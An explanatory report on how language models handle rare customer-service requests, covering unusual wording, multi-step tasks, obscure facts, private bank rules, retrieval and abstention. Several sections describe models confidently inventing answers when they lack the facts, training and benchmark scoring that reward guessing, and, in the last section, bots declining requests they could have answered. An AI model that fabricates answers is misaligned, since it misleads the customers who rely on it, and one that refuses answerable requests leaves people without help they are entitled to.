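
Broad pretraining helps most with rare requests that are unusually worded, and not at all with those that depend on a rule found only in one company's documents. Rare public facts fall in between. In one large test, the strongest models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested, but they couldn't reliably produce a quarter to a third of them without extra computation. Intent classification tests can't show these differences because they sort requests only by intent.

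### Four ways for a request to be rare

A request can be rare because it is worded unusually, combines tasks that are rarely combined, or depends on an obscure fact or on a private rule or record.

- Unusual wording: a customer writes "the cabbie's driven off with my plastic" instead of "I lost my card". Pretraining should help a great deal here. The training text contains many ways of saying the same thing, whereas an intent classifier may have only a few dozen examples.
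- An unusual task built from familiar parts: a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit in the same conversation. Pretraining probably covers both tasks, but the model must also work out how one affects the other.
- A fact that few people have written about: a customer of an online shop asks whether a battery fits a camera that sold a few thousand units in 2009. The answer is public, so the training text may include it, but perhaps only once or twice.
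- A private rule or record: a customer asks how long her bank keeps a lost card frozen before cancelling it. Pretraining can't supply the answer, because the bank never published it. It could even do harm, since the model has learned from other banks' rules and may give one of those instead.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also divides the long tail, sorting rare knowledge into linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal kinds. These categories describe what models tend to lack. For a company with a failing bot, asking where the right answer could have come from is more useful, because that determines the remedy.

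### Unusual wording

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used one language model to rewrite requests to email assistants in different styles and another to check that each version still asked for the same thing. In one of their three tests, the assistant answered questions about the archived emails of the energy company Enron. In the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, it carried out tasks with software tools. The table gives the results for their main model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

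| | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Change with casual wording | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Change with indirect wording | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Change with formal wording | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |

The changes are in percentage points. Casual wording, such as slang, contractions and lowercase typing, did little or no measurable harm, and none of its changes is statistically significant. Indirect wording did the most harm. A customer who writes "I'm still seeing that gym charge" hints at a request without making one, and on ToolTalk such wording cut the success rate by more than two fifths.

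But the losses don't follow rarity very closely. Formal English isn't rare in training text, yet scores on the two tool tests fell 12 to 14 points when requests were formal. Chen and colleagues found that formal versions often moved the main verb into a subordinate clause. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the assistant used no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. How plainly the customer states the request seems to matter more than how common the words are.

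Dialect had a smaller but more consistent effect on the email questions. Versions with the grammar of Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian or Black South African English lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Chen and colleagues applied as many dialect features as they could, so accuracy would probably fall less on most real messages. Among languages with little training text, Badhe and colleagues describe much larger losses for some African languages and for Indian languages typed in Latin letters.

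Spelling errors affect some models much more than others. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on intent labelling without examples. Lowercase text had no measurable effect on accuracy and missing punctuation had almost none, but typos reduced it. One model lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as a later model of similar size from the same developer. The first model also had the highest accuracy on clean text, so a team can't judge robustness from an ordinary accuracy score.

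Rewording an invalid request can also lead a model to accept it without flagging the problem. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tests small models that translate operators' requests into service-level objectives, which are measurable performance targets. The models were supposed to reject invalid requests, such as those that contradicted themselves. Longer or messier versions lowered the rejection rate in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 points. Adding a few examples to the prompt made the drop smaller. The study used small models and technical requests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to customer service.

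### New combinations of familiar tasks

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank in which an agent serves simulated customers. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise her credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Many agents did the two jobs in the order the customer mentioned them. Mistakes in which one step blocks another made up about 5% of the failures.

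Small models fail much more often when a task has more parts. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) combines simple web-page modules into longer tasks, with 100 tasks of each length. When the number of modules rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%.

Some decline is inevitable because longer tasks have more chances to fail. If each component failed independently, the success rate at eight components would be the three-component rate raised to the power 8/3. That gives 65% for Qwen3-8B and 92% for GPT-4o-mini, far above the observed rates. Combining components therefore seems to add difficulty beyond that of the components themselves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports the same pattern more widely, with agents that get most individual tool calls right often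 failing the whole task.

Both tested models are small, and GPT-4o-mini is also old. Better software around the model also helps. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* proposes a method that raised success at eight components to 61% and 88%. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) explains why such software might work. A harness, the program that controls what goes into each call to the model, can split a new problem so that every call resembles something from training. Models trained with one such harness solved tasks 2 to 64 times longer than their training tasks.

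This suggests that a pretrained customer-service bot handles an odd request much better when it involves two or three steps than when it involves eight. In Rasa's example, a customer couldn't visit a branch because of a broken leg, and the bot had to make only one inference and offer one alternative.

### Facts that few people have written about

Two papers from 2023 found that language models do worse on obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned its subject. Mallen and colleagues found that a model's own memory was reliable only for popular subjects. Larger models did better, and Kandpal's group found that within the BLOOM family, accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size (recounted in Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). Many researchers concluded that models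 lacked the capacity to store rare facts.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, question that conclusion. A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't produce it in reply to that question. They test separately whether the model has stored the fact (which they call encoding) and whether it can produce it (which they call recall).

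To test encoding, the researchers give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact. The model passes if it either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact with the passage still provided. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and the other two reverse the direction and ask for the band.

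The model attempts each question eight times. Its grade on question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out answers that a grader can't classify as either. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. The model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four questions.

Calderon and colleagues ran this test on 13 models with 2,150 facts. The frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 25–33% of them (26–34% in the paper's results section) without thinking, that is, without generating intermediate text before the answer. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

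Popularity made little difference to encoding but a large difference to recall. The table compares facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least viewed fifth. The last row adds the reported gains from thinking to the row above.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Unpopular pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
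| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

The recall gap often exceeded 25 points across frontier models. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded and could recall without thinking, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for unpopular ones. If it had encoded the unpopular facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so little of the problem comes from storage.

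With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. Gemini 3 Pro recalled unpopular facts with thinking almost as often as it recalled popular facts without thinking. This benefit may depend on training. The smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no special training for thinking, became less consistent when prompted to reason step by step.

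The models could also pick out answers that they couldn't produce. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to supply the answer, but generally no harder when it chose from four options. A bot might therefore do better on obscure facts if its software gives the model a short list of candidates, such as the cameras in a shop's catalogue.

The size of the recall problem depends partly on how strict the test is. A model needs one pass out of two to count as having encoded a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. A customer asks only one question, in one direction, so GPT-5 would fail less often in that setting than the headline figure implies. Wording differences between the paired questions had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. This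 fits the email results, where a plain question in casual language did almost as well as the original.

### How much size makes up for rarity

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall with a harder task. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared each reference with bibliographic databases. Smith and colleagues multiplied the resulting accuracy score by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

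One of them co-founded the service, so the other four compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The ratings matched 94.4% of the time, and the service never rated an invented reference as real.

For the main analysis they used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1:

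quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19.

Here S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text, and P is the model's size. The coefficients make sense only if P is in billions of parameters. Size and topic frequency together explain about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599), compared with 42% for size alone.

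A model needs roughly twice as many parameters to do as well on a topic that is ten times rarer. The tenfold drop in S lowers log₁₀ S by 1 and therefore z by 0.46. To restore z, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46 / 1.48, or about 0.31, and 10^0.31 is about 2. For a topic a thousand times rarer, the model needs about 8.6 times as many parameters. When Smith and colleagues scored only whether the title was right, the coefficients changed to 2.08 and 0.52, which gives a factor of 1.8 for each tenfold step.

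Twice the size may sound like a modest price, but the range of topics is very wide. The formula gives these qualities for the most and least common topics in the study:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1,600 billion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

As language models get larger, the gap in performance between common and rare topics widens before it narrows. Small models do badly on both. Larger models improve first on common topics, and rare topics catch up only when performance on common ones is close to its maximum. A company that moves from a small model to a medium one could therefore see better answers overall but a bigger drop in quality on rare requests.

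The last row extrapolates beyond the models used to fit the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that wasn't among them, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a wider gap than the formula predicts. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. The rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

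The models' errors look like filler for the requested list. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The prompt asked for only the list, which left little room for a note that the references had run out.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' measurements are compatible because they tested different facts, tasks and models, but the studies seem to recommend opposite remedies. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come less from larger models than from better use of what models have stored, while Smith and colleagues find that models must be much larger to handle rare topics.

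Every fact in Calderon and colleagues' test comes from Wikipedia, so even the least viewed pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. Many papers on rural school dropout probably appear in far fewer places than those subjects do. A request for ten references also requires more of the model than a question that names the band Love and Money and asks for one detail about it. The request names only a topic, so the model has to come up with each paper and get its authors, title, year and journal right.

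Calderon and colleagues also found that size matters among smaller models. The share of facts that Gemma 3 hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded almost all the facts on the test, but most of the models in Smith and colleagues' fit are far from that point. The fit also leaves out thinking models, so it can't show how much thinking would help.

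There is still disagreement over why a strong model fails on a rare reference. It may never have stored the reference, or it may have stored it too weakly to produce it from a topic alone. Smith and colleagues' explanation allows for both. They suggest that a model packs many facts into overlapping patterns and recalls a fact only when its signal is stronger than the interference from the others. One could find out by giving a model the first half of a reference it failed to list and seeing whether it completes the rest, but neither group did this.

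Li's results give some support to the view that stresses model size. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, with the hardest including questions about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, size predicted accuracy closely (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, as the gain of 0.0013 a month was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If developers were getting better at training models to recall what they store, accuracy at a given size should have risen. However, Li's questions go well beyond Wikipedia, so recall could still have improved for better-known facts.

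A large model that thinks before answering has a reasonable chance of giving the shop's customer the right battery type for the 2009 camera if it appears on a Wikipedia page, and a much worse chance if it appears only in an old manual.

### What retrieval adds, and where it fails

With retrieval, the model doesn't have to recall the fact. For each message, the software searches an index of the company's documents and adds the best matches (often five or ten) to the model's input, so the model only has to read the answer. One copy of a document in the index is enough, even if people have rarely written about the subject elsewhere.

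Retrieval works well when the answer is in one place. In Chen and colleagues' email test, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of questions correctly from five retrieved emails, although most of the details would have mattered only to people at Enron. The emails have been public for years, so the model may have seen some in training, but Chen and colleagues instructed it to use only the retrieved ones.

Private rules are harder to follow when a request depends on many of them. In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, the agent has to find its instructions in 698 documents. An average task needs about 19 of them and 9.5 tool calls, and it counts as a success only if the bank's database is exactly right at the end. One customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze her card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it. A model that understood her request perfectly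 would still do the wrong thing if it didn't have the rules.

| What the agent could use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No documents (average of all models) | about 2% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt (best model) | about 12% |
| A search of the documents (best model) | 25.5% |
| Only the documents the task needs (best model) | 39.7% |

The 2% comes from two of the 97 tasks, both of which check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when the documents contain none. With pretraining alone, the agent completed almost none of the other tasks. Retrieval helped a lot, but the agent still failed three quarters of the tasks.

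Search problems explain only some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 39.7% of the tasks when it was given exactly the right documents and at best 24.7% when it had to find them. Better search could raise its score by about 15 points, but it failed about 60% of the tasks even with the right documents. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark has no matching tasks based on public rules, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the rules being private and how much from the length of the tasks.

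Retrieval can fail in several ways, such as when a search misses the right document because it matches the wrong words. When Chen and colleagues padded requests with chatter, a search method based on shared words found the right email 28 points less often, and answer accuracy fell by 26 points. A method that learns which words matter found the email almost as often as before, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. A bank that uses the older, shared-word method could have the same problem when a customer tells the whole story of her taxi ride.

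When the document isn't there at all, the safe response is to report that the answer is missing. In Chen and colleagues' test, when the model hadn't received the right email, it gave a confident answer far more often than it reported that the fact was absent. This happens because of how developers train and score models.

Even with the right email, the model gave 118 wrong answers across the main versions of the requests. The largest group contained claims the email didn't support.

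Errors from outdated documents may be the hardest to notice. Suppose the bank shortens its one-week wait for lost cards to three days but leaves the old article in the index. The bot finds the old article and repeats it accurately. A grounding check of the kind Fini recommends would pass the answer because a document supports it. Shi and colleagues generated their bank's documents from one consistent set of facts, so their benchmark doesn't measure this kind of error.

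### For which kinds of rarity is the tail flatter?

The optimists' case is strongest for unusual wording. Strong language models do almost as well when a customer uses slang or types carelessly, as long as she says what she wants. Similarly, the noise in Rodrigues and Vas's recordings hurt Claude less than it hurt the word-count classifier. Performance probably also falls off less with rarity when a request combines a few familiar tasks, but the evidence on longer requests comes mostly from small models.

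For public facts, the gap between rare and common ones has narrowed greatly in what the largest models store, but less in what they can produce. The best available estimate of the remaining gap is 12.5 points, for Gemini 3 Pro with thinking, and it applies only to facts that are obscure by Wikipedia's standards. Results from Li and from Smith and colleagues suggest a steeper drop for facts more obscure than those.

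Pretraining doesn't help with a company's private rules, whether common or rare, because it includes none of them. A bot has to get them from the company's own documentation. Companies probably write and update more articles about common problems than about rare ones, so a bot that relies on retrieval may still do worse on rare problems. The customer who left her card in a taxi wrote an unusual message, but the model's main difficulty would be finding out whether her bank wants the card frozen or cancelled.

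## Why does a language model answer when it does not know?

If a bank's help articles don't cover a card left in a taxi, the bank's bot should tell the customer it can't find the rule. Language models often make one up instead, for two main reasons. During pretraining, a model learns to produce the kinds of statements people write, including precise statements about things its training text barely covers. Later training and testing tend to reward a guess more than an "I don't know".

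Neither reason makes wrong answers inevitable. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fails to give a correct answer in Artificial Analysis's current test of factual recall, it usually declines to answer, and only 11% of these failures are wrong answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a model's training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about Ana, Ben and Carla. The Good-Turing method, which goes back to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new by dividing the number of people who appear exactly once by the total number of statements. Here that is 3/10, or 30%.

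We can see why this works by hiding one of the ten statements at random. Three times out of ten, it will be about Ana, Ben or Carla, and the other nine won't mention that person. Someone who had seen only those nine would therefore meet a new name 30% of the time.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, imitates its training text. If it imitates well, about 30% of the birthday statements it writes will be about people whose birthdays aren't in that text. It can't work out those birthdays from other people's, so it will get nearly all of them wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

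Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". Their version uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

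error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays) and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, a term explained below. Take a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero. With 100 million training examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the model must get at least 18% wrong. With only a million examples, the floor drops below 8%.

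The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. The recognition test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this test. A model that can't tell a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates will therefore write false birthdays.

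The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes on facts that follow a rule. The theorem also assumes that the questions resemble those in training, that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these last assumptions fail, as they do in practice.

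A bank's rule that it cancels a lost card after a week is arbitrary, since it doesn't follow from other banks' rules. A model that has never seen the rule can't work it out by reasoning. But reasoning can help a model count letters. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly.

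The size of the effect in real models is less certain. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, notes that one version of the 2024 theorem's bound gives no useful limit once the training text is large enough, and that Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about probabilities to avoid this. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in experiments that the strength of the effect varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. They treat the theorem as a qualitative guide, so a company shouldn't calculate its bot's error rate from a count of rare facts.

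The floor also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never makes things up. It would answer a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Calibration doesn't imply much knowledge. A forecaster who forecasts the average annual frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

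Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated because it penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model's high probabilities were too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, and training would normally make that change. The δ in the theorem measures how much improvement of this kind remains at one probability level.

People seldom write down that they don't know something, such as a stranger's birthday. A base model imitates their writing, so it will rarely answer "I don't know" when asked for such a fact.

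Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a model useful, such as fine-tuning it on sample replies and rewarding it for good ones (reinforcement learning). The best-known evidence on how this affects calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning damaged that calibration. Zhou and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that a model's confidence can become a poor predictor of whether it is right.

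Those charts cover one old model and one question format, so they don't settle how well today's models are calibrated. A loss of calibration also doesn't have to mean more errors, since the system that combines a calculator with a list of answers is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense but never wrong. The effect of post-training on errors depends on which behaviour it rewards.

### When guessing pays

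Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair despite invented details.

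They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by the positive number 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than t.

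With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which corresponds to a target of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. The same rule set the rejection threshold for older chatbots, with a needless fallback losing one point.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini got 24 of every 100 questions right and 75 wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, o4-mini scores −201 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than both.

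This argument shows that training for ordinary benchmark scores would encourage guessing, but not that this is why real models guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to an experiment. It tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on sample replies and training on preferences mostly made the model better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made it worse, as expected if the incentive encourages guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that the reward caused the drop, but they tested only one family of models stage by stage.

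Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful. This may be why, in the test on Enron's emails, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a confident answer far more often than it reported that the fact was missing.

### Models from 2020 to 2023

Zhou and colleagues, who found wrong answers replacing avoidance in early language models, also show where the change came from. They collected about 4.2 million replies from ten GPT, ten LLaMA and twelve BLOOM models. The five tasks included sums with up to 100 digits, anagrams of up to 20 letters, and questions asking for the largest city within a given distance of another. They also surveyed people about how hard such questions seemed, and used the results to put all five tasks on one scale of difficulty.

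The LLaMA and BLOOM families include nine pairs of models with the same pretraining, and developers tuned only one model in each pair. Tuning alone replaced much of the avoidance with wrong answers. Larger untuned models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo and fell again with GPT-4. The change was weaker in LLaMA.

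As questions got harder, these models made more errors, and their rate of declining to answer rarely rose faster than their error rate. A cautious system would decline harder questions more often. The city task comes closest to testing rare requests, because it measures difficulty by how little known the city is. On that task, the last three GPT models avoided obscure cities somewhat more often, but the correlation was weak. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct.

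Tuned models were better in one way, though not consistently. When they failed to answer, they more often admitted that they didn't know, instead of rambling as raw models had.

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' replies and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect, avoidant or "unsure". People often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognise as hard. This mistake was rare enough for people to supervise the models safely only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. For example, a reader can compare an anagram's letters with those of the proposed answer without having solved it.

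Zhou and colleagues note that most participants were not experts and that the researchers had no data on how often such prompts occur in real use. Their study therefore can't show how often models err in practice. They also gave the models no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), so the models had no instruction to decline when unsure.

### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models became widespread after that study, which didn't include them, and at first they were worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others omit essential information, such as a question that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A reply counted as an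 abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. Size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. But training for reasoning did matter, since two reasoning models abstained from unanswerable questions 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from.

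Letting models reason for longer before answering didn't solve the problem. When the reasoning model s1.1 could generate up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) before answering instead of 512, it got more answerable questions right, but it abstained about as often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still answer both.

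The taxi case is most like a question with missing context, because the answer depends on a bank rule that the model may not have. Post-training made Tülu 3 worse at declining to answer such questions, and the sharpest drop came during fine-tuning on sample replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those samples included few questions of this kind. If so, developers could reduce the problem by adding more.

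The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a system prompt describing when a model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without a significant rise in needless abstentions. A company can add such a prompt to its bot in an afternoon, though the researchers doubt that it can fix the underlying weakness.

### Current rates on obscure facts

All of those models are now old. The best recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test made up of questions that do have answers, but ones few models can recall. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search or other tools and are told to answer only if confident.

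The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the percentage answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, which means it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, so it answered 24% wrongly.

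The table gives these and other results, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, which come from DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The last column gives the published or implied "hallucination rate", which is close to the hidden share defined earlier but also counts partly correct answers as failures. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

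| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Wrong answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
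| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the best net score on the original questions rose from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the progress seems to come from better recall. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 49% to 24% of questions. If the hidden share of failures had stayed at 81%, wrong answers would still have fallen to 27%, because Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly. The sceptics are right that most of its remaining failures are hidden, but it has about half as many hidden failures as GPT-5.

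Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception to this pattern. It gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 on the same questions, but fewer than a quarter as many wrong ones. If only correct answers counted, Claude would lead 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Gemini leads 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a target of 75%, Gemini would lead by about 45 to 2. Both models might have answered differently under another stated penalty.

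Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it has the top net score. Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three that Artificial Analysis lists, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but it has only about a billion parameters and can hardly have stored many of the answers.

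These percentages don't apply to a customer-service bot. Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose questions that leading models found hard, so error rates on everyday questions should be lower. A bot with a search tool also relies less on recall. The results do show that a strong model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, so not every leading model now behaves like GPT-4, which Zhou and colleagues found almost never avoided answering.

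### What abstention costs

A model that abstains more will also withhold some correct answers, even if it is perfectly calibrated. In an invented example, a bot receives 100 rare questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 60% sure for 30 and 20% sure for the other 30, and these probabilities are accurate.

| Confidence target | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Declined, but would have been correct |
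|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 6 |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 24 |

The 50% target removes 24 errors but also six correct answers. Raising it to 75% removes another 12 errors but also 18 more correct answers. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as with a classifier's threshold.

Real models can't be expected to do this well, because their confidence isn't perfectly accurate. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a model by stating several targets and comparing its accuracy and error rate at each. As the target rises, a model that responds properly would answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right. They leave open whether existing models do this.

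Published comparisons give only a rough idea of how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining more often. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and only two fewer correct ones. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 17 fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and nine fewer correct ones. The models in each pair differ in factual knowledge as well as in how readily they abstain, so the lost correct answers may have little to do with abstention.

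Zaera and colleagues' hybrid allows a cleaner comparison because they tested the same language model before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model caught far more out-of-scope messages, but about half of the messages it flagged were still ones the company's system could have handled.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were usually right to, but this result depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a bot declines 70% of the requests it can't answer and 5% of those it can. If half of all requests are unanswerable, about 93% of its refusals are justified. If only 5% are unanswerable, which may be more realistic for a bot with a narrow job, the figure drops to about 42%, and the bot could have helped most of the customers it turns away.

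## Can a user or a simple check tell a confident error from a correct answer?

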